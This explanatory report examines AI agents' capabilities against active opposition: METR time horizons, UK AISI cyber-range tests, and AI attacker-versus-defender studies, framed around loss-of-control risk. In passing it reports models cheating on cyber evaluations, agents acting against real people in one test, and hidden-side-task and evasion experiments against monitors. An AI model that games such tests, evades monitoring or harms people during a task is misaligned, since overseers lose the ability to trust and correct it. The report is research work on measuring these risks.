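# AI Agents Against Active Human Opposition: Evidence and Its Bearing on Loss of Control

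## Task horizons and what an active opponent adds

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers mostly test agents when nobody is trying to stop them. They give the agent a bug to fix or a program to write, leave it alone and check the result. A smaller body of evidence covers agents that face an opponent, whether the defenders of a computer network, rival teams in a hacking competition, human players of strategy games, or members of the public trying to trick a chatbot. This evidence is relevant to the old worry in AI safety that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, because people who saw this happening would presumably fight back.

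The task horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do unopposed. It is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time skilled humans need for it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Their chart of horizons against model release dates is now often used in arguments about how fast AI is progressing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In their introduction, Kwa and colleagues also mention the risk of AI systems replicating and adapting outside human control, and note that many developers have committed to using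 capability measurements to decide which safeguards they need.

### How METR computes a horizon

The calculation needs a set of tasks, the time each takes a human, and a record of how often an agent succeeds. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that backtests financial trades.

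The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. For the HCAST tasks, these were professionals who worked in the same software environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than the others. The more than 800 timed attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only. For 21 tasks without a human timing, the researchers estimated the length. Each agent tried each task about eight times. Software scored the runs, and the researchers counted a run as a pass if its score met a threshold set near human performance.

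METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each agent. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When $t = h$, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

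Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 0.6$, with logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of task length is one step. A one-hour task is one step below the horizon, and the agent's chance of completing it is $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%. An eight-hour task is two steps above, so the chance falls to $\sigma(-1.2)$, about 23%. The 80% horizon is where $\sigma(x) = 0.8$, which gives $x \approx 1.39$. Dividing by $\beta$ puts it 2.3 steps below two hours, at about 24 minutes. This is a fivefold drop from the 50% horizon, roughly what Kwa and colleagues found in real agents.

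On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) has a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those years.

The formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the curve on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An agent therefore progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

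### What the number does not mean

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR posts its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure the amount of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers.

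METR puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but success varies widely between tasks near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Task horizons are based on how long tasks take a competent newcomer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on five real issues from one of METR's own repositories. The type of task affects horizons even more. One of the paper's main authors reports in a later METR note that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images.

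Those are cautions about reading the number. Kwa and colleagues also list ways in which the tasks themselves differ from real work, and here opponents come in directly. The tasks mostly run in a static environment, meaning a test setting that changes only when the agent under test acts on it. No task involves another autonomous agent, and the paper says that competing with one would probably make tasks harder, because the agent would have to predict what a complex rival will do and respond in real time. Very few tasks punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder can cost a player a game of chess. Few require the agent to husband a scarce resource. And since a program does all the scoring, the tasks have to have answers that a program can check. (Agents did worse on tasks that were "messier" in these respects, though they improved at a similar rate there.)

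Five tasks in the suite ask the agent to write code that is robust to an adversary. If no task involves another autonomous agent, that adversary presumably runs against the finished code and does not respond to the agent while it works.

### Horizon measurements in late 2026

AI agents have been getting too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but this helped only briefly. By March, Cotra (2026) was reporting in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimated task horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses.

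METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents pass almost every task and too few remain to distinguish a strong agent from a much stronger one. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR responded with new measurements on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes the capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The main result, which Faisal (2026) relays from The Information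 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A working month of 167 hours is about two doublings longer than a 40-hour week, so if that pace held, horizons would reach a month around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues also forecast when horizons would reach one month, and their full trend line put it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm.

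Progress is less impressive on tasks that cannot be graded automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Estimates of any single model's time horizon are quite uncertain, but the growth trend is more robust. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, estimated that correcting errors in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no cut or a cut of 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts instead raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would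 move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version. It therefore seems reasonable to trust METR's estimate of the growth rate and to treat "a working week" as an order of magnitude.

A more basic criticism concerns real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is weaker because METR did not measure the longer horizons, which were converted from a separate index of AI capability. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain away entirely, and it fits what METR says about tidy tasks. The gap also appears in ordinary research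 work, where agents face vagueness and missing context but nobody is trying to make them fail.

### What an opponent changes

Active opposition means people or systems that notice an agent, adapt to it, investigate it and act to defeat it while it works. A burglar picking the lock of an empty house faces none. The lock gets no harder as he works, and a slipped pick sets him back a few seconds. If the owners are home, they may hear him, bolt the door, look out to see who is there, and call the police or let the dog out. A locksmith would still need the same time to open that lock on a workbench, but that time becomes a poor guide to whether the burglar gets in.

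An active defender adapts, changing the problem in response to the agent's attempt. This fits poorly with METR's formula, where the task length $t$ is a single number that people establish in advance. Against an adapting opponent, a task has no fixed length, because the time it takes depends on who is defending and what they have noticed so far, which depends on how the agent has gone about the work.

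Defenders investigate to establish who is acting, what they have already done and what they are after. METR scores only the final result of its tasks, so an agent that leaves stray files and failed commands behind scores the same as a tidy one. Investigators can use those traces as evidence. An agent could complete every step it planned and still fail a day later because someone read the logs and reversed its work.

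Defenders can also counterattack, acting against the agent itself as well as its plan. They might revoke its access, shut down the machines it runs on or mislead it with false information. A mistake that would only delay the agent by a minute in a static environment can then end the attempt. The agent's speed, which the task horizon leaves out, also matters, because a fast agent may finish before defenders can stop it.

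Some obstacles resemble active opposition but fall short of it. An account that locks after three wrong passwords is part of a static environment, because it changes only in response to the agent and by a rule its designers fixed beforehand. Monitoring comes closer to opposition. METR's progress report describes an experiment in which agents pursued a hidden side task while doing an ordinary one, and a second AI model reviewed their actions and tried to spot the deception. How often the monitor succeeded depended on the relative strength of the two models. This setup involves detection and a little investigation, but no counterattack unless somebody acts on the alarm.

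Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Both conditions are necessary, so an agent that strays from its instructions but stops when an engineer ends the process does not qualify. The second condition involves human opposition, because people would try to regain control by searching for the system, cutting off its access and closing the gaps it used. A separate question is whether an AI system would have to overcome that opposition, or could end up outside human control because people trusted it or were not paying attention.

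Task horizons may be a poor guide to the risk of losing control because METR measures them without opponents, and a loss of control would involve opponents. Horizons could overstate the risk if agents that can do a week's work unopposed fail once people resist them. They could understate it if speed or the number of agents, which horizons ignore, matters a lot in a conflict.

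## Cyber ranges without defenders: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Hacking is an obvious place to look for evidence about active opposition, because companies do not want intruders in their computers. But much of the public evidence on how well AI agents can hack comes from networks that nobody is defending. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs the best-known tests. It puts AI agents on cyber ranges, which it describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps.

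AISI also gives models shorter puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These test individual skills. An intruder in a real company has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks, so a model can be good at the puzzles and still fail at a full attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles in April 2026. A year earlier, no model had solved any at that level. Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack in only three of ten attempts.

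### How AISI scores a range

Experts build each of the earlier ranges as a chain of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which each step of the attack leads to the next, starting just after the intruder has got onto the network. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the main score is the number of steps the agent completes, usually averaged over ten runs. AISI also counts the runs in which the agent finishes the whole chain. It plots the number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of computing effort. A run ends at 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

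Counting the steps an agent completes shows whether it failed at the start or nearly succeeded, but not why it failed. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of one range and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall like this could mean the agent lacks the security skill for that step or cannot sustain a long plan. Results also depend on the token limit. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more.

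Models may also have achieved some of the recorded successes by cheating, without carrying out the attack that the test was meant to measure. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

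The attempts behind that average were uneven. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the other seven runs, barely better than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement came from the few runs that finished, and a typical failed run still ended a little past halfway.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

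Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives its length as seven steps. These must be harder or larger than the steps of The Last Ones, because models took longer to beat Cooling Tower. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

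Both ranges are easy targets. AISI calls them small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network. Some small companies may be no better protected, so the results have some relevance to real attacks. But they are weak evidence of how an agent would do against a well-run network, even one that nobody is monitoring.

### Cyber task horizons

AISI also estimates task horizons for hacking, using METR's general approach. Two ranges are too few for this, so the estimates come from its collection of narrower tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It mostly reports the horizon at 80% success, and it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

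In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, horizons would multiply by almost six in a year, compared with a little under three at the earlier rate. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the limit. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Without the token limit, it could not calculate horizons because the models hardly ever failed. METR had the same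 problem with its software tasks.

Other estimates of the pace are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against the times of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Their close agreement is decent evidence that unopposed hacking ability was growing very fast before the latest models arrived. However, none of these tests involved an opponent, and AISI says its own results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

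### Zero Energy

AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, including tighter controls on administrators' accounts and software that automatically blocks threats on individual machines.

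AISI also planted no attack route in Zero Energy, so nobody knew in advance whether one existed. The builders of The Last Ones had put a weak path into its network, so an agent that failed there had missed a route that existed. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) states that the aim in Zero Energy was to see whether models could discover and exploit a route on their own. AISI told the agents only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

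AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs on one network are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by luck.

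GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Many headlines instead cited its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that some coverage, by setting this run against the five months AISI spent on the range, compared passing a test with building it. AISI has not said how long human attackers take on Zero Energy, so nobody can place the range on a task-horizon scale.

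AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

### How far the Zero Energy result goes

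AISI attached many caveats to Zero Energy, some much more important than others. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the released versions to do. This is a serious limitation for assessing criminal misuse, but less serious for loss of control, because an AI system operating outside human control might well be free of its developer's usual filters.

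A configuration mistake also gave the agents an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The head start cannot have been enough by itself, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed. In the next version, AISI will run separate tests for agents starting outside the network and agents starting inside it.

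Other simplifications could have made the task easier or harder. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real employees and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate, so an attacker had fewer weak points to try but also less to search through. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Internet access was off throughout. AISI had tightened its controls on access after agents in another test acted against real people, an incident it disclosed in August (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved them.

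The automated protection could block an action, but no security team read the alerts, and no person or AI system responded to them. This is the most important caveat for judging agents under opposition. A median run of GPT-6 Astra lasted nearly two days. That would be a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed in a company with a competent security team, and Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether the agent would have stayed undetected that long.

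AISI says that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A hardened target is a system that has been well secured beforehand, so a model can meet this definition without facing a defender who responds.

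### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests and includes a separate score for avoiding detection.

The largest, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular labels the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" ones, 30% of "Medium" and 39% of "Hard", so the labels are an imperfect guide to how often a model succeeds. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

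The third set consists of 22 narrower tasks in three categories:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Its 52% on evasion therefore doesn't reflect the same chance of failure on every task, and some of the tasks seem to be beyond it.

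AISI also ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, where Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. Whatever improved between Sol and Astra made a huge difference on an unwatched network but, on Irregular's evidence, almost none to staying hidden. Irregular's evidence covers only 22 tasks across all three categories, and well-scoped tasks like these probably measure evasion of fixed detection systems, not of a person who has become suspicious. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that stealth improves along with other capabilities.

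Irregular also says that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model always got through a hardened network, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had a protection switched off, older updates and an unintended way past its outer machines, whereas FrontierCyber uses current products. Zero Energy alone does not show that a carefully secured system offers no resistance to these models.

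### Being noticed and being opposed

In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI listed two omissions from its ranges. The ranges had no active defenders, and they did not penalize agents for actions that would set off security alerts. A test could add either feature without the other.

AISI could make agents work quietly without adding an opponent, by ending a run at the first serious alert or subtracting points for each one. The environment would still be static, because the rule would be fixed beforehand. An opponent who changes the network would also force agents to adapt. If an agent sets off an alert three hours into a 15-hour attack, defenders may start investigating, reset passwords and disconnect machines, and the agent then has to spend the other 12 hours on a network that no longer matches what it has learned. An agent that is very good at staying quiet might cope badly with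 this, while a noisy one might recover well or finish before anyone reads the alert.

The Astra models faced no penalty for noise in Zero Energy, so it is also hard to guess how they would behave if stealth mattered. Any noise they made there might reflect a lack of skill or only a lack of incentive, and AISI's success rates don't show which.

An agent that solves a range can carry out the attack if nobody interferes. A route existed, the agent found it without human help, and each attempt cost little enough to repeat many times. An intruder also needs all of this against a defended network, so the result removes one reason to think an attack would fail. It does not show how likely the agent is to succeed once defenders respond. That chance could be close to the undefended rate or close to zero.

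Failures on an undefended range are more informative, because an agent that cannot get through an undefended network will presumably not get through the same network with a security team in it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures still offer some reassurance, although AISI says that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the outcome. The Astra models' results no longer offer that reassurance. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and said that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had stronger protections, but AISI has yet to report results from a range with active defenders. Other researchers have begun to test AI attackers against AI defenders.

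## AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tests what a defender changes by running the same AI attacker on the same network twice, once alone and once against an AI defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells AI security agents, and the rest work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks. The paper declares no competing interests, but one of its main findings is that Alias Robotics' own small model can be a good defender, so the headline figures are worth checking against the tables.

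### The two conditions

In the static condition, the attacking agent works alone, as in AISI's ranges. In the dynamic condition, a defending agent works on the network at the same time. The defender reads the logs for signs of an intruder and can change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, isolate machines or set up decoys. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 in every run with a defender. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics designed for customers to run on their own hardware.

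The defender began with large advantages. It received a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker received an entry point and had to map the network itself. On the two CYBER RANGES networks, the defender also had a 30-minute head start. The paper mentions no head start on the simpler networks, from a research platform called MHBench, but the defenders' instructions there warned that an attack was coming soon.

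On MHBench, the researchers compared three ways of placing defenders: one agent on a single machine that the attacker was likely to pass through, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent in charge of all the machines. Sessions lasted 60 minutes, and the score was the number of flags the attacker collected, one per machine. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the researchers counted the machines over which the attacker gained full administrative control and recorded how long it took.

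The researchers ran each combination of network, placement and defending model once. They acknowledge that defenders behave differently between runs and that one run is not enough to assess a defender.

### Total lockdown on the small networks

| Defenders | Flags taken on 6 machines | Flags taken on 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
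| One agent in charge of all machines | 0 | 0 |

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but on the larger one the fall was from 67%, because the unopposed attacker never reached the last ten machines.

Guarding one machine achieved little. On the six-machine network, the attacker bypassed the guarded web server and used a second one with the same weakness. On the larger network, one of the three guarded machines was in an area the attacker never reached.

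Full coverage worked, partly because the defenders were fast. They secured everything on the six-machine network within 3 to 15 minutes, while the unopposed attacker had needed 29 minutes to take its first flag. Full coverage was also cheap, at $1.31 to $6.41 per session for a single agent in charge of all the machines.

However, the defenders' method makes this result much less impressive. On the 30-machine network, they blocked traffic so thoroughly that nobody could reach any of the servers. Their instructions told them to keep services running, but the study did not score them on it, so unplugging the machines would also have earned 100%.

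### Two professional ranges

The CYBER RANGES networks are more realistic, and the results on them were mixed. One is a military exercise that models a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. The attacker eventually took over 16 machines when there was no defender, including some outside the original 15, but took over none when Opus 4.6 was defending.

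This was the clearest case of active opposition in the study. The defender noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and had blocked it across the outer network 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to bypass the block and failed.

But comparing 16 machines with none overstates the defender's effect, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16, while the defended run lasted under seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines, so a fairer estimate of the defender's effect is a reduction from a few machines to zero.

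The other network belongs to a fictional technology company and has about 20 machines, of which the attacker found 13. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 of them in 4 hours 11 minutes. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six in 12 hours 9 minutes, so the paper claims a threefold slowdown and 45% fewer machines lost. The attacker still won because it gained control of the company's central directory of accounts. The defender had changed passwords across the network but overlooked its own monitoring system, and this oversight undid much of that work.

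The 45% figure depends on which of the two undefended sessions is used as the baseline. In the session not used for that figure, the attacker also took six machines, though crashes on some workstations limited it. The slowdown has slightly better support. The attacker took over the central directory about four and a half hours into the run against Opus 4.6, but after only 1 hour 44 minutes against alias2-mini.

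The same group soon ran more tests on these two networks. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.6 imitate five state-linked hacking groups, each against both defending models on both networks, for a total of 20 runs. The attacker won all ten runs on the company network and none on the military network, although in one military run it took two machines after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won, and that the choice of defender made no difference.

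The choice of defender appears to have affected how much damage the attacker did. On the company network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even with only five runs for each. The better defender limited the losses on this weak network but did not prevent defeat. On the military network, it is hard to tell whether the defender contributed anything, because the barriers between parts of the network were already strong.

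### A poor attacker that sometimes defends well

As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags across eight MHBench networks, where Opus 4.6 captured 67, and one of 27 in a separate practice lab. As a defender on MHBench, it stopped the attacker as completely as Opus 4.6 did whenever it covered the whole network, and it often worked faster.

An attacker has to find a route through an unfamiliar network, and each step depends on the last. The MHBench defenders, by contrast, could apply a standard list of security measures to machines they already controlled, without knowing what the attacker would try. A small model can do that, especially if nobody penalises it for cutting off the servers.

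On the military network, alias2-mini also lost no machines, but it did little to protect them. It put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place before it arrived, seem to have protected the machines.

On the company network, where those protections were weaker, the attacker took 11 machines against alias2-mini, the same number as with no defender. alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The paper calls this ten times faster, but it is closer to six. alias2-mini then ran 66 agents in parallel, most of them on tasks unrelated to the attack, and changed no domain passwords. Four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine.

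Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that alias2-mini performed worse because they had tuned its instructions for Opus 4.6, which is plausible but untested. They also argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as AI improves, because better models help both attackers and defenders. But the alias2-mini results show that one model can be hopeless at attack and adequate at routine defence, so a better model might improve one side much more than the other.

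### Keeping services running

Real defenders have to keep their own services running while they protect them. An earlier study by the same group, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) in *Cybersecurity AI*, shows how much this availability constraint matters. The researchers entered agents in 23 matches of an attack-defence contest, a hacking competition in which each team attacks its rival's system while keeping its own running. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each fielded one agent to attack and one to defend, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

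The attackers broke into the rival machine in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3%). The defenders fixed at least one vulnerability in 25 of 46 (54.3%). Defence therefore looked easier. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The edge disappeared under stricter definitions of success:

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival machine | 13 | 28.3% |
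| Fixed a vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed one and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and suffered no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Fewer than half of the teams that fixed a vulnerability kept their services fully up, compared with 14 of the 21 teams that fixed nothing. Attackers may have caused some of the outages, but Balassone and colleagues report that the defending agents often broke services by altering settings unrelated to the vulnerability. Outages decided ten of the 11 matches that had a winner, because the teams had equal attacking scores and the one with better uptime won. The other 12 matches were draws.

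The study does not show that attack and defence are equally hard for AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between break-ins and fixes with full availability runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so either side could have a real advantage. The two tasks are also hard to compare, because fixing one vulnerability doesn't stop an attacker who uses another. Fifteen minutes is short for a full attack, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. A later paper from Alias Robotics says the study refuted the idea that AI favours attackers, which is a much stronger claim than the data support.

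Independent work has also found that AI defenders tend to harm their own systems. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a project of three American universities and a security company, connected a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, directly to a network's raw security logs during an attack. The researchers recorded the actions it chose without carrying them out. Of 469 actions, 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine and only 18 were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more expensive model, chose wrongly in all 20 sampled cases.

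The researchers then added software that condensed the logs into short reports on who was doing what. With those reports, GPT-4o mini chose four actions in seven minutes, all correct. Much of the self-harm may therefore come from how people feed information to the model, which they can fix without a better model.

The availability constraint also depends on what defenders think is at stake. A company with an ordinary intruder will hesitate to switch off its systems for a day. People who believed they were losing control of an AI system might accept much longer outages. A lockdown like the ones on MHBench would then count as a real defence, provided it covered every machine the AI could use.

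### Adding game theory

The same company has tried giving agents an explicit plan for dealing with an opponent. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR). A language model first turns the records of an exercise into an attack graph, which maps the positions an attacker could reach and the steps between them. An algorithm then treats the graph as a game and computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The system adds a short summary of the result to the agent's instructions and updates it as the agent works.

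In one worked example, the defender should watch one position 67.4% of the time and another 32.6%, and the attacker should divide its attempts between two routes in the same proportions. If both do this, the attacker succeeds about 3.5% of the time, and neither can do better by changing only its own proportions. The recommendation depends on the accuracy of the graph, which matched 70 to 90% of the positions that human experts marked.

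In 44 attack exercises, the success rate was 20.0% without G-CTR and 42.9% with it. If the runs were split about evenly, that is four or five successes compared with nine or ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

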